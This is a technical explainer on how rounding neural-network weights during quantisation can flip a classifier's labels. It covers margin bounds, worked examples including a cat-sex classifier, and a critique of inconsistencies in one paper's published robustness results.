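# Weight quantisation and label changes in neural networks

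## How rounding the weights can change a label

Quantisation shrinks a neural network by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Most of these numbers are weights, which the network multiplies by its inputs and intermediate results. Training usually leaves each weight as a 32-bit or 16-bit number, and quantisation rounds it to the nearest value on a coarser grid, which takes only 8 or even 4 bits to store. Engineers use quantisation to fit networks onto phones, sensors and other cheap hardware, and to lower the cost of running large networks on servers. The drawback is that rounding changes every weight slightly, which changes the network's outputs, so the network gives a different answer than before for some inputs.

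### Scores, labels and the decision boundary

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It computes a score for each class (many papers write "logit"), and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Suppose a photograph receives 4.1 for cat, 3.8 for dog and −2.0 for lorry. The label is cat, and the margin, the highest score minus the second highest, is 0.3. In *MCEL*, Yayla and Kumar (2026) use this margin to measure how much disturbance to its weights a network can tolerate before its label for a given input changes.

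Each neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, then adds the products together with a constant called the bias. In every layer but the last, it then applies a function such as ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. The last layer produces the scores, which therefore depend on both the input and the weights, so changing either can change the label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two leading classes tie. Quantisation changes the weights, which moves this boundary while the input stays the same.

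A label flip occurs when the boundary passes over an input, so that the quantised network and the original, full-precision network give that input different labels. Hardware engineers use the similar term "bit flip" for a fault that turns a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Yayla and Kumar study bit flips, but their results are also relevant to rounding because both change the weights. They trained networks with a loss function that enlarges the margins, and when 1% of the bits were inverted, these networks outperformed conventionally trained ones by up to 15% in accuracy.

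### Uniform quantisation

The most common scheme spaces the permitted values evenly. Let Δ be the rounding step, the distance between neighbouring grid values, which Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, call the scale factor. A weight w becomes an integer q, and the integer turns back into an approximate weight ŵ, as follows:

q = clamp(round(w/Δ) + z), ŵ = Δ · (q − z)

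The zero-point z is an integer that shifts the grid so that zero is represented exactly. For weights, z is often 0. The clamp keeps the integer within the range that the available bits can represent, e.g. 0 to 255 for 8 bits.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, quantise three example values with Δ = 0.1, z = 10 and 8 bits. The value 3.7 becomes 47 and comes back as 3.7, while 3.75 becomes 48 and comes back as 3.8. The value 30 would need the integer 310, but the clamp limits it to 255, so it comes back as 24.5. The 0.05 error in 3.75 is a rounding error, which never exceeds half a step, whereas the 5.5 error in 30 is a clipping error, which has no such limit.

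A designer can avoid clipping by widening the grid, but this makes the step larger. If the grid is symmetric about zero and just reaches the largest weight, the step is max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1) for b bits, the formula in *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (2025). With a largest weight of 1, the step is 0.0079 at 8 bits and 0.143 at 4 bits, about 18 times as coarse. A single outlier can make the grid too coarse for all the other weights. If one weight in the layer is 4, the 4-bit step grows to 0.57, and every weight smaller than about 0.285 in size rounds to zero. Engineers therefore often accept some clipping. Abushahla, Varam and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*, describe ways of choosing the range, including minimising the total squared error and cutting off the range at a percentile of the values.

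Rounding can happen after training (post-training quantisation), or training can simulate the rounding so that the network adapts to it (quantisation-aware training). Nagel and colleagues found that post-training quantisation is enough in most cases to produce an 8-bit network with close to the original accuracy. The biases usually stay at 32 bits because there are few of them.

The reason to quantise weights for small devices is to save memory. A weight takes four bytes at 32 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, has 148,242 bytes of weights at 32 bits, according to *Deep Microcompression* (Busoye, Busoye and Eigbe, 2026). They would take about 37,000 bytes at 8 bits and 18,500 at 4. The ATmega328P, the chip on the Arduino Uno hobby board, has 32 KB of flash memory for weights and program together, so LeNet-5 is too large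 for it at 8 bits but fits at 4.

Working memory can be a tighter limit than storage for the weights. The ATmega328P has 2 KB of working memory, and LeNet-5's intermediate results need nearly three times as much. Busoye and colleagues compressed the weights to 2,640 bytes but still could not run the network on the chip. They could run only a version with more of the early layers removed, which had an accuracy of 98.17%, compared with 99.42% for the original.

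Larger microcontrollers leave only a little more room. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) gives 250 to 500 KB as the usual limit for a model on a chip with 512 KB to 1 MB of flash. All of these chips can multiply integers, but many lack hardware for floating-point arithmetic. Abushahla and colleagues report that an 8-bit integer multiplication uses about a twentieth of the energy of a 32-bit floating-point one.

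The arithmetic is the same for large networks. A language model with 27 billion weights needs 108 GB at 32 bits, 27 GB at 8 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Google's *Gemma 3 QAT Models* lists 54 GB for a model of this size at 16 bits and 14.1 GB at 4 bits. The extra 0.6 GB at 4 bits presumably comes from scale factors and from parts of the model stored with more bits.

### When a label is safe

Suppose rounding changes each score by at most η. Let a be the class with the highest score and b any other class. At worst, a's score falls by η and b's rises by η, so the gap between them shrinks by 2η. If the margin was above 2η, a still has the highest score and the label stays the same. The photograph with a margin of 0.3 keeps the label "cat" as long as every score changes by less than 0.15.

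*Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiseleva, 2026) states this condition for the true class's lead over its rivals, which guarantees that a correct label stays correct. The same condition applied to the network's top-scoring class guarantees that the label stays the same, whether it is right or wrong. The factor of 2 is needed because both scores can move, so a network with a single output and a fixed threshold needs a gap of only η. *Spec2Weights* (2026) contains a one-sided rule of this kind for the tiny rounding errors of 32-bit arithmetic, under which the decision equals the exact one if the exact output clears the threshold by more than the accumulated error. Even a full-precision network therefore has a very thin band of inputs around its boundary where rounding determines the label.

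The 2η condition is sufficient but not necessary. If rounding raised every score by 5, η would be 5 but no label would change, because only differences between scores matter. A useful η is also hard to find in advance. The bound in *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* (2025) multiplies the largest weight change by a product of layer norms, where a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any of its neurons. In a ten-layer network whose norms are all 5, each term of the bound contains the factor 5⁹, about two million, so the bound is correct but almost never small enough to certify an input.

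It is more informative to follow the margin of one particular input. Write m for that margin and eᵢ for the rounding error in weight i. The derivative ∂m/∂wᵢ is the rate at which the margin rises as weight i rises, and the list of all these derivatives is the weight gradient. For small errors,

new margin ≈ m + Σᵢ (∂m/∂wᵢ) · eᵢ

Without clipping, no error is larger than Δ/2. The sum is therefore at its most harmful when every weight moves by the full half step in the direction that lowers the margin, and the loss is then

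worst shift = (Δ/2) · Σᵢ |∂m/∂wᵢ|

Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness*, derive this expression for a general function of the weights and apply it to the training loss. The same derivation works for the margin. An input is fragile when its margin is small relative to its worst shift. If the margin is larger than the worst shift, no rounding with step Δ changes the input's label, as far as the linear approximation holds. If the margin is smaller, whether the label changes depends on which way the individual weights round.

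For rounding in the last layer alone, the expression is exact up to the point where the label changes, because the gap between two classes is the difference between two weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs zⱼ. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) show in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* that if each weight moves by at most ε, the gap moves by at most 2ε · Σⱼ|zⱼ|. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, Δ/2, so it moves the gap by at most Δ · Σⱼ|zⱼ|. An input that produces large values of |zⱼ| is therefore more exposed to rounding, though large values also tend to widen its margin.

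The worst shift hardly ever occurs, since it requires every error to have the harmful sign. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, and all n gradient entries have the same size, the standard deviation of the shift is smaller than the worst shift by a factor of √(3n), or about 330 for the 37,000 weights of LeNet-5. Many inputs whose margin is well below the worst shift will therefore keep their labels. *Generalized Depthwise-Separable Convolutions for Adversarially Robust and Efficient Neural Networks* (2021) restates an upper bound from earlier work on the probability of a changed decision. The bound accordingly contains the squared gradient entries divided by the squared gap between the scores.

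The linear approximation also has limits. Alizadeh and colleagues added noise the size of 4-bit rounding to all weights of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and found that the actual rise in the loss correlated strongly with the rise predicted from the gradients but did not match it exactly. Adding the next term of the expansion is difficult because finding its worst case is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. For a deep network, a large ratio of margin to worst shift therefore suggests that rounding will not change the label, but does not prove it.

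Many schemes also round the inputs and the activations (the values that pass between layers), which adds errors that the weight gradient doesn't account for. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen give the example of a very small network quantised to a 4-bit grid with step 1/15. For the input (0.7, 0), its two scores are 0 and 0.01 before quantisation. Rounding changes the input 0.7 to 11/15, the weight 0.9 to 14/15 and the resulting activation from 0 to 1/15. The first score rises to about 0.067, which exceeds 0.01, so the label changes. The input (0.8, 0), with original scores of 0.09 and 0.01, keeps its label.

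### A classifier with two weights

A classifier with two weights is small enough for every quantity to be exact. Let

g(x) = 0.62·x₁ − 0.47·x₂ − 0.05

be the score of class A minus the score of class B. The label is A where g is positive and B where it is negative, and the margin is the absolute value of g. Rounding to a step of 0.1 turns 0.62 into 0.6 and −0.47 into −0.5, while the bias stays at −0.05. The rounding errors are −0.02 and −0.03, so g changes by −0.02·x₁ − 0.03·x₂. Since the weights enter only as multipliers of x₁ and x₂, the weight gradient of g is the input itself, and the worst shift is 0.05 · (|x₁| + |x₂|).

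| Input | g before | g after | Worst shift | Margin ÷ worst shift | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.65) | 0.0165 | −0.0150 | 0.0625 | 0.26 | flips from A to B |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.3670 | 0.3400 | 0.0600 | 6.1 | stays A |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.0120 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 2.4 | stays A |

The input (0.1, 0) keeps its label, although its margin was smaller than that of (0.6, 0.65), which flips. Its score multiplies one weight by 0.1 and the other by zero, so no rounding to this grid could have changed the score enough to flip the label. The flip for (0.6, 0.65) depended on the direction of rounding. If each weight had rounded by the same amount in the opposite direction, the margin would have grown to 0.048.

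The boundary of this classifier is a straight line, and quantisation tilts it from x₂ = 1.32·x₁ − 0.106 to x₂ = 1.2·x₁ − 0.1. Inputs between the two lines change label. Measured along x₂, the strip between the lines is 0.0055 wide at x₁ = 0.1 and 0.065 wide at x₁ = 0.6, about twelve times as wide. If both inputs range from 0 to 1, the strip covers 4% of all possible inputs, and every label change is from A to B.

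Inputs near the boundary therefore tend to flip first. Among inputs that are about equally sensitive to the weights, those with the smallest margins are the first at risk. Where sensitivities differ, judging the risk requires comparing each input's margin with the worst shift that rounding could cause. It also follows that a network cannot meet a definition of robustness that forbids every flip if the boundary moves at all within the permitted inputs.

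### Margin, confidence and distance

"Near the boundary" can mean at least three different things, and they do not always agree.

The margin is a difference between scores, and its size means little on its own. A margin of 0.3 may be ample in one network and negligible in another. For example, doubling every weight and bias in the last layer doubles all margins without changing any labels. The quantisation step and the rounding errors also double, so rounding still changes the labels of exactly the same inputs.

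Confidence is an output between 0 and 1 that users read as the probability of a class. Classifiers usually compute it with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum over all classes. With two classes, confidence depends only on the margin. In the two-weight example, (0.6, 0.65) has a confidence of 0.504 and (0.9, 0.3) has one of 0.591. With more classes, confidence also depends on the scores below the top two. If the top score is 0.5 above the second and far above the rest, the confidence is about 0.62. If the top score is 1.0 above nine equal scores, the confidence is only 0.23, although the margin is twice as large. Ranking doubtful inputs by confidence can therefore give a different order from ranking them by margin. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use "classification confidence" to mean a margin.

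Distance in input space is the length of the smallest change to the input that would bring it to the boundary. To first order, it equals the margin divided by the length of the margin's input gradient, which lists how fast the margin changes with each input value. In the two-weight example that length is 0.778 everywhere, so the distances are in the same order as the margins: 0.021 for (0.6, 0.65), 0.472 for (0.9, 0.3) and 0.015 for (0.1, 0). In a deep network the gradient varies between inputs, so an input with a larger margin can be closer to the boundary. For example, an input with a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 10 is about 0.1 from the boundary, while one with a margin of 0.5 and a gradient of length 1 is about 0.5 from it.

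Distance to the boundary is the natural measure of robustness to input noise, such as a speck on a lens. The effect of rounding depends instead on the weight gradient, so an input can be robust to noise and fragile to rounding, or the reverse. Kiseleva estimates how far rounding moves the boundary by dividing the change in the gap between two scores by the length of the input gradient. The input (0.6, 0.65) was 0.021 from the boundary, which moves by an estimated 0.040. The input (0.1, 0) was 0.015 away, and the boundary moves by only 0.003. Kiseleva treats a high ratio of movement to distance as a warning. But the length of the input gradient cancels out of that ratio, so to first order it contains the same information as the shift in the margin divided by the margin.

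### Flips and errors

A label flip is a disagreement between two networks, and the original network may have been the one that was wrong. If the true class of (0.6, 0.65) is B, quantisation has corrected a mistake. With more than two classes a flip can also replace one wrong label by another. Accuracy registers only the balance:

change in accuracy = (labels corrected − labels spoiled) / number of inputs

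If quantisation makes 100 correct labels wrong and 100 wrong labels correct, accuracy stays the same even though 200 labels have changed. Similarly, Kiseleva's 6-bit image classifier lost 0.29 percentage points of accuracy, while 5.3% of its decisions changed. The literature does not always distinguish label changes from losses in accuracy. Yayla and Kumar, for instance, use "misclassification" for any departure from the undisturbed network's prediction, whether or not that prediction was right.

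When accuracy holds, whether a flip matters depends on how people use the labels. *When Bits Break Recourse* (Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that advise people on how to get a better decision, e.g. by telling an applicant who was refused credit which small change would lead to approval. Because the advice is designed to be the smallest change that works, it tends to place the applicant just across the boundary, where the margin is small. If the lender computes the advice with the full-precision network but makes decisions with the quantised one, the applicant may make the change and be refused again. On Adult, a standard data set of census records, 12.1% of such recommendations gave a different outcome after quantisation by a method designed only to preserve accuracy. Yahyati and colleagues reduced this to 6.1%, at matched accuracy and the same number of bits,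 by also training the quantised network to give the desired label at the recommended points.

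## A classifier of cats: the strict definition and its relaxation

Testing a quantised network on a sample of inputs shows how many of them change label, but it guarantees nothing about other inputs. A guarantee for all inputs requires a definition of what rounding may change. *Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization* (Murthy, Das and Islam, 2019) proposes five such definitions and applies them to three very small networks using an automated solver. The smallest network, which classifies cats as male or female, has only three parameters, so most of its results can be checked by hand.

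### Five definitions

Each of the three networks has a single output between 0 and 1, its confidence that the input is male. The label changes at a threshold l, which is 0.5 in all three. The list of all parameters (weights and biases) is p, and their full-precision values are p₀. The confidence at input x is f(x, p), and the label is N(x, p). The parameter bound δ is the largest change that a definition allows in any single parameter, and the domain D is the set of inputs that the guarantee should cover. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ⟹ means "implies".

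1. Bounded change of confidence at one input x₀. No parameter change within δ moves the confidence by more than ε:
 ∀p: |p − p₀| ≤ δ ⟹ |f(x₀, p₀) − f(x₀, p)| ≤ ε
2. Bounded change of confidence over the whole domain:
 ∀x in D, ∀p: |p − p₀| ≤ δ ⟹ |f(x, p₀) − f(x, p)| ≤ ε
3. Unchanged label at one input x₀:
 ∀p: |p − p₀| ≤ δ ⟹ N(x₀, p₀) = N(x₀, p)
4. Unchanged label over the whole domain, called strict parameter robustness here:
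 ∀x in D, ∀p: |p − p₀| ≤ δ ⟹ N(x, p₀) = N(x, p)
5. Unchanged label for every input whose confidence is at least σ away from the threshold, called margin-relaxed robustness here:
 ∀x in D, ∀p: |p − p₀| ≤ δ and |f(x, p₀) − l| ≥ σ ⟹ N(x, p₀) = N(x, p)

The formula for margin-relaxed robustness has a misprint in the original, where "≤ δ" appears after σ instead of after |p − p₀|. Read literally, it would put no limit on the parameter change and would require σ to be at most δ. The formula that Murthy and colleagues wrote for the solver places both conditions correctly, so the intended meaning is clear.

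The definitions follow earlier ones for small changes to the input. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, preferred to bound the change in confidence because such a bound also makes sense for an input near the boundary, where it is unreasonable to require an identical label. But a bound on confidence does not determine whether the label changes. A rise from 0.499 to 0.501 flips the label, while the much larger rise from 0.70 to 0.90 leaves it unchanged.

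The quantity σ is a difference in confidence, although the figure that illustrates it shows two lines at "σ distance" from the decision boundary. The cat classifier's lines of equal confidence run parallel to the boundary, so each value of σ corresponds to a fixed distance. One value of σ for this classifier is 0.024, and a cat has to gain about 81 g of body weight to move from a confidence of 0.5 to 0.524. Someone who read σ as a distance in kilograms would place the line 24 g from the boundary and miss most of the cats at risk. In a network with ReLU neurons, the lines of equal confidence can bend, so that no single distance corresponds to σ.

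### Why the strict definition fails

Murthy and colleagues call the strict definition "very strict" and expect quantisation to change the labels of at least some inputs near the boundary. A short proof shows that this is unavoidable for most networks, however small δ is.

Let z be the logit, the weighted sum that the network turns into a confidence with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A confidence of 0.5 corresponds to z = 0. The proof needs three conditions:

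- z varies continuously with the input;
- the domain is connected, i.e. it does not fall into separate pieces;
- both labels occur in the domain.

Then z is negative at one input and zero or positive at another, so by the intermediate value theorem it takes every value in between. Some input therefore has a logit between −δ and 0. Raising the output bias by δ, which is a permitted change, lifts that logit above 0 and flips the label, so the strict definition fails for every δ greater than zero.

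Engineers often leave the biases at full precision, but this rarely fixes the definition. Changing a weight in the last layer can also shift the logit at the boundary, as long as the value it multiplies there is not zero. In the cat classifier, changing the weight on the body-weight input by δ moves the logit of a 2 kg cat by 2δ, twice as much as changing the bias by δ.

As a result, the strict definition is useless for comparing networks. No network that meets the three conditions satisfies it, so a careful 16-bit version fails just as a crude 4-bit one does, although far more inputs may change label in the 4-bit version. A network that labels every cat male, with some margin of confidence, would satisfy it easily.

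The exception is a domain of separate points, none of which is close enough to the boundary to change label. A fixed test set or the readings of a digital instrument can form such a domain, because separate inputs can leave a gap between the two labels. The cat classifier shows that how coarse the readings must be depends on δ.

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about changes to the input and also restricts its guarantee to inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence.

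### The cat classifier

The data describe 144 adult cats, 47 female and 97 male. Murthy and colleagues trained a single neuron on 78% of them and obtained

z = −3.515 + 0.0758·H + 1.181·W

where W is body weight in kilograms. The label is male if z is at least 0. On the remaining cats the classifier was right 87.5% of the time, compared with about 67% of all 144 cats for a rule that always answers "male".

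H is the cat's heart weight, not its height as the paper says. The data come with the statistics language R, and R Documentation's *Anatomical Data from Domestic Cats* lists only three columns: sex, body weight in kilograms and "Hwt", the heart weight in grams. R Documentation's *Weight Data for Domestic Cats*, the page that Murthy and colleagues cite, describes the same measurements for the male cats. The error does not affect any of the calculations, only their interpretation.

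Suppose each of the three parameters can change by up to δ. Since H and W are positive, the worst shift of the previous section, with δ in place of half a rounding step, is

δ · (1 + H + W)

For a single neuron this limit is exact, and a label can flip when the size of the logit is at most as large. (A male cat whose logit falls to exactly 0 stays male, so for male cats the logit has to be strictly smaller than the limit.)

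A cat with a heart of 9 g and a body weight of 2.3 kg has a logit of −0.116, which gives a confidence of 0.471 and the label female. At δ = 0.01 the limit is 0.01 × 12.3 = 0.123, which is larger than 0.116, so the label can flip. At δ = 0.005 the limit is only 0.0615, so the label cannot flip.

The same cat illustrates the exception for finite sets. If the domain contains only this cat and a second one with H = 12 and W = 3, whose logit is 0.938, neither label can flip at δ = 0.005, so the classifier is strictly robust on this domain. If the domain instead contains every reading of a scale accurate to 0.1 g, it includes a 2.3 kg cat with a heart of 10.5 g. That cat's logit is −0.0028, and changing each parameter by just over 0.0002 is enough to flip its label. Restricting the inputs to digital readings therefore helps only if the readings are coarse or δ is very small.

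The limit also depends on the units of the inputs. If the heart weight were recorded in tens of grams, the first cat would have H = 0.9 and the weight on H would be 0.758. The full-precision classifier would give every cat the same label as before, but the limit at δ = 0.01 would drop from 0.123 to 0.042, and the first cat's label could no longer change. In the original units, a change of 0.01 is 13% of the weight on H but less than 1% of either of the other two parameters, and H multiplies the error by 9 or more. Rescaling the inputs before training may therefore improve robustness more than an extra bit of precision would.

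### Every permitted change and the rounding actually applied

All five definitions cover every parameter change within δ, but quantisation applies only one of those changes. For rounding without clipping, the natural choice is δ = Δ/2, where Δ is the rounding step. The cat classifier illustrates how much caution is added by covering every change.

Rounding the classifier's parameters to a step of 0.02 gives −3.52, 0.08 and 1.18. The cat with H = 9 and W = 2.3 now has a logit of −0.086 and is still labelled female, although some other change of up to 0.01 per parameter would have changed its label to male. Rounding to a step of 0.01 happens to give the same three numbers. For cats that weigh 2.3 kg, the label changes at the following heart weights.

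| Parameter change | Heart weights affected | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Any change up to 0.01 | 8.92 to 12.64 g | 3.72 g |
| Any change up to 0.005 | 9.68 to 11.51 g | 1.83 g |
| The actual rounding, with step 0.01 or 0.02 | 10.08 to 10.54 g | 0.46 g |

The worst case at δ = 0.01 covers a range eight times as wide as the range where the actual rounding changes labels. It also includes flips in both directions, whereas the actual rounding only changes labels from female to male at this body weight.

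The wider guarantee is useful when the exact rounding is still unknown, e.g. because the engineer has not yet chosen the grid or expects to retrain some weights slightly. One proof then covers every grid with a step of up to 2δ. When the quantised network already exists, the guarantee is stronger than its user needs.

### How the solver looks for a counterexample

For larger networks there is no simple formula for the limit, so Murthy and colleagues used dReal, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. An SMT solver takes a logical formula, which may include arithmetic, and determines whether any values of the variables make it true. To prove that a network is robust, the user enters the opposite claim, that some parameter change within δ changes the label of some input in the domain. If no values satisfy this formula, the network is robust.

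*Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) describes the underlying search, called branch-and-prune. The solver starts with a box that assigns an interval to every unknown. It calculates which values the formula could take over the box and removes parts that cannot contain a solution. When it can remove no more, it splits one of the intervals in half and repeats the process on each of the two smaller boxes. The search ends when no boxes remain, or when the solver reaches a box on which the formula holds to within a small tolerance.

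The cat with H = 9 and W = 2.3 illustrates the solver's first steps. With δ = 0.005, the three parameters can produce any logit from −0.178 to −0.055. All of these are negative, so no parameters in the box change the label, and the solver can discard the whole box at once. With δ = 0.01, the range is −0.239 to 0.007, which includes positive values, so the solver keeps the box and narrows it down to parameters that classify the cat as male.

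The solver has two possible answers, "unsat" and "δ-sat". The δ in "δ-sat" is a numerical tolerance unrelated to the parameter bound δ, so it is called the tolerance here. In *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) define "unsat" to mean that the original formula has no solution. They define "δ-sat" to mean that a slightly loosened formula has a solution, where, for example, the condition x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ tolerance. If only the loosened formula has a solution, the solver may give either answer.

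The loosening is necessary because no exact method can decide every formula of this kind. Gao and colleagues note that the general problem is undecidable once formulas can contain the sine function, but show that it becomes decidable when variables have bounded ranges and a tolerance is allowed. dReal's default tolerance is 0.001.

In a robustness check, "unsat" proves that no label in the domain flips, but "δ-sat" may be a false alarm caused by an input that comes very close to the threshold without crossing it. The user can check by running the network with the parameters and input that the solver returns.

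The solver finds the best values of ε and σ by optimisation. For ε, it searches for the largest change in confidence that any permitted parameter change can cause. For σ, it searches for the input whose confidence is furthest from the threshold but whose label can still flip. Margin-relaxed robustness then holds for any σ above that value. The search is needed because a large enough σ excludes every input, so any network would satisfy the definition. Kong and colleagues treat optimisation as a search for a point that no other point beats, and the results are correct only to within a tolerance.

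### The results and an inconsistency

The other two networks predict an athlete's sex from height and weight. Murthy and colleagues trained them on the records of 11,538 competitors at the 2016 Olympic Games. Each has three hidden neurons and one output neuron. In one network the hidden neurons use ReLU, and in the other they are linear, meaning they pass on their weighted sums unchanged. Training accuracy was 77.19% with ReLU and 77.36% with linear neurons.

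The published results for whole domains are as follows. The last column is an addition, and the next paragraphs explain it.

| Network | δ | ε | σ, male | σ, female | Entries with σ above ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.005 | 0.00691 | 0.024 | 0.021 | both |
| Cats | 0.01 | 0.05054 | 0.052 | 0.040 | male |
| Athletes, ReLU | 0.005 | 0.166 | 0.082 | 0.076 | none |
| Athletes, ReLU | 0.01 | 0.0825 | 0.165 | 0.144 | both |
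| Athletes, linear | 0.005 | 0.545 | 0.268 | 0.218 | none |
| Athletes, linear | 0.01 | 0.219 | 0.44 | 0.34 | both |

The value of σ determines the confidence a user should require. For the linear athlete network at δ = 0.01, the guarantee covers only athletes with a confidence above 0.94 or below 0.16. For the ReLU network, it covers those with a confidence above 0.665 or below 0.356.

However, the table cannot be right as it stands, because σ can never exceed ε. Take an input whose confidence is σ away from the threshold, and suppose some permitted change flips its label. The new confidence is on the other side of the threshold, or exactly on it, so the confidence has moved by at least σ:

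|f(x, p₀) − f(x, p)| ≥ |f(x, p₀) − l| = σ

Since ε is the largest move anywhere in the domain, σ ≤ ε, but seven of the twelve values of σ in the table violate this inequality. A correct ε also provides a margin-relaxed guarantee by itself, because no input further than ε from the threshold can flip.

The ε column has a second fault. When δ doubles from 0.005 to 0.01, ε falls by about half for the ReLU network and by more than half for the linear one. The largest move cannot get smaller, because every change allowed at δ = 0.005 is also allowed at δ = 0.01.

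The cat classifier shows which column to trust. Its σ has an exact solution. Among the cats that can only just flip, the one with the most extreme confidence has the lightest body and therefore the heaviest heart, because the limit δ(1 + H + W) grows with H. All the cats in the data weigh at least about 2 kg. Setting W = 2 and δ = 0.01, the condition for a male cat becomes

0.0758·H − 1.153 = 0.01 · (3 + H)

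The solution has a heart weight of 18.0 g, a logit of 0.210 and a confidence of 0.552, so σ = 0.052. The same calculation gives σ = 0.040 for female cats, and 0.024 and 0.021 at δ = 0.005. All four values of σ agree with the table.

This agreement also indicates that the program that produced the table looked for flips. The optimisation problem for σ, as Murthy and colleagues print it, requires the two labels to be the same, when it should require them to differ. Solving the printed version would find the most confident cat that can keep its label, giving a far larger σ.

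The value of ε for cats at δ = 0.005 is wrong. At this δ, the confidence for the cat with H = 9 and W = 2.3 can change from 0.471 to 0.486, a difference of 0.015, which is more than twice the supposed maximum of 0.00691. At δ = 0.01, ε is too small by less than 0.002. The solver's tolerance might explain that error, but it could not explain the gaps of 0.08 and 0.22 for the athlete networks.

The two ε entries for each athlete network may be in the wrong order. Swapping them makes ε rise with δ and removes all four violations in those rows, but it creates a new one because the linear network would then have σ = 0.268 and ε = 0.219 at δ = 0.005. Another possible cause is an error in the optimisation problem for ε, which as printed lets x range over the domain but evaluates the network at the fixed input x₀. If the program contained the same error, each ε would describe a single input. Neither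 explanation is certain, and the ε column is best left unused.

The σ values for the athlete networks have no independent check like the one for cats. But after conversion from confidences to logits, they grow by factors of 1.8 to 2.3 when δ doubles, as expected.

### Is ReLU more robust?

Murthy and colleagues conclude that the ReLU network is much more robust than the linear one. The σ values support this for the two networks they trained, since σ is at least twice as large for the linear network in every entry and 2.5 to 3.5 times as large in most. The faulty ε values also support the conclusion, whichever order they belong in. The two networks have almost the same accuracy, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the difference in robustness.

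ReLU could plausibly cause the difference, because small changes to a ReLU neuron's incoming weights have no effect on its output while its sum is well below zero. But with only one network of each type, the difference could also come from the particular weights that training happened to produce.

The linear network shows how much the weights matter. A linear sum of linear neurons is itself a linear sum, so the network computes the same kind of function as the cat classifier and could be rewritten as a single neuron with three parameters. The single neuron would label every athlete identically before quantisation but would react differently to rounding. In the three-neuron version, an error in a hidden weight is multiplied by the output weight that follows it, so large output weights that nearly cancel each other would make the network fragile without affecting its accuracy. Showing that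 ReLU itself helps would require training many networks of both types from different starting points and comparing the spread of σ.

### From 13 parameters to thousands

If every neuron has a bias, each athlete network has 13 parameters. A search over the whole domain then has 15 unknowns, the parameters and the two inputs. Halving each interval once would produce 2¹⁵ = 32,768 boxes, although pruning removes many of them early. LeNet-5, the digit reader from the previous section, has tens of thousands of weights, too many for a direct search of this kind.

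The problem is milder for proofs about input changes, where the weights are fixed. A ReLU network is then a set of linear equations once the solver knows which neurons are active, but in the worst case the solver has to try all 2ⁿ combinations for n neurons. Katz and colleagues reported in 2017 that their solver, Reluplex, could handle several hundred neurons when checking the surroundings of one input, but only a few dozen when checking a whole domain. For one input to a network with 300 neurons, their slowest check took more than ten hours (38,161 seconds) on a single machine.

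When the weights can change too, the equations are no longer linear, because from the second layer on they multiply unknown weights by unknown activations. Knowing which neurons are active does not remove these products. Checking parameter robustness therefore needs a solver that handles nonlinear formulas, such as the one used here. The number of unknowns also grows with the number of weights as well as the number of inputs.

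Murthy and colleagues left convolutional networks and longer parameter lists to future work. They expected that realistic networks would need a compositional method, which analyses parts of the network separately and combines the results. Another way to reduce the work is to compare the original with one particular quantised network, giving up the guarantee for every change within δ. The parameters are then known, so a search over the athletes would have two unknowns instead of 15. CoMPAQt, a system by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, takes this approach and calculates how large the quantised network's margin must be to guarantee the original label.

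## How much rounding one input can bear: a probabilistic and a certified bound

A guarantee for all possible inputs is unattainable, and even a relaxed version takes a lot of computation to prove. It is easier to ask how coarse the rounding can get before one particular input changes label. Researchers have answered this in two ways. One treats the rounding errors as random and bounds the probability of a label flip. The other calculates a radius, a size of weight change below which no combination of rounding errors can flip the label.

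### A bound on the probability of a flip

*Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning* (Sakr, Patil and colleagues, 2016) derives an upper bound on the "mismatch probability" of a linear classifier, the chance that its quantised and full-precision versions give different labels. A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b and chooses the label by its sign, as the cat classifier does.

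Suppose an engineer rounds only the weights and the bias, with step Δ. The score shifts by Σᵢ xᵢeᵢ + e_b, where eᵢ is the error in weight i and e_b is the error in the bias. If each error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, its variance is Δ²/12. The variances of independent errors add up after multiplication by the squares of the inputs, so the shift has variance

V = Δ² · (‖x‖² + 1) / 12

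Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared inputs, and the 1 comes from the bias. Chebyshev's inequality states that a random quantity with mean zero and variance V reaches a size of m or more with probability at most V/m². Let m be the margin, |w·x + b|. A shift of that size flips the label only if it points towards the boundary, which by symmetry happens half the time. Therefore

P(flip) ≤ Δ² · (‖x‖² + 1) / (24 · m²)

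Rounding the inputs as well, with step Δₓ, adds Δₓ² · ‖w‖² / (24 · m²). This leaves out the products of weight errors and input errors, which are usually tiny.

For an input with ‖x‖² = 15 and a step of 0.05, the bound on the probability is about 0.17 at a margin of 0.1 and a hundred times smaller, 0.0017, at a margin of 1. Each extra bit halves the step, which divides the bound by four.

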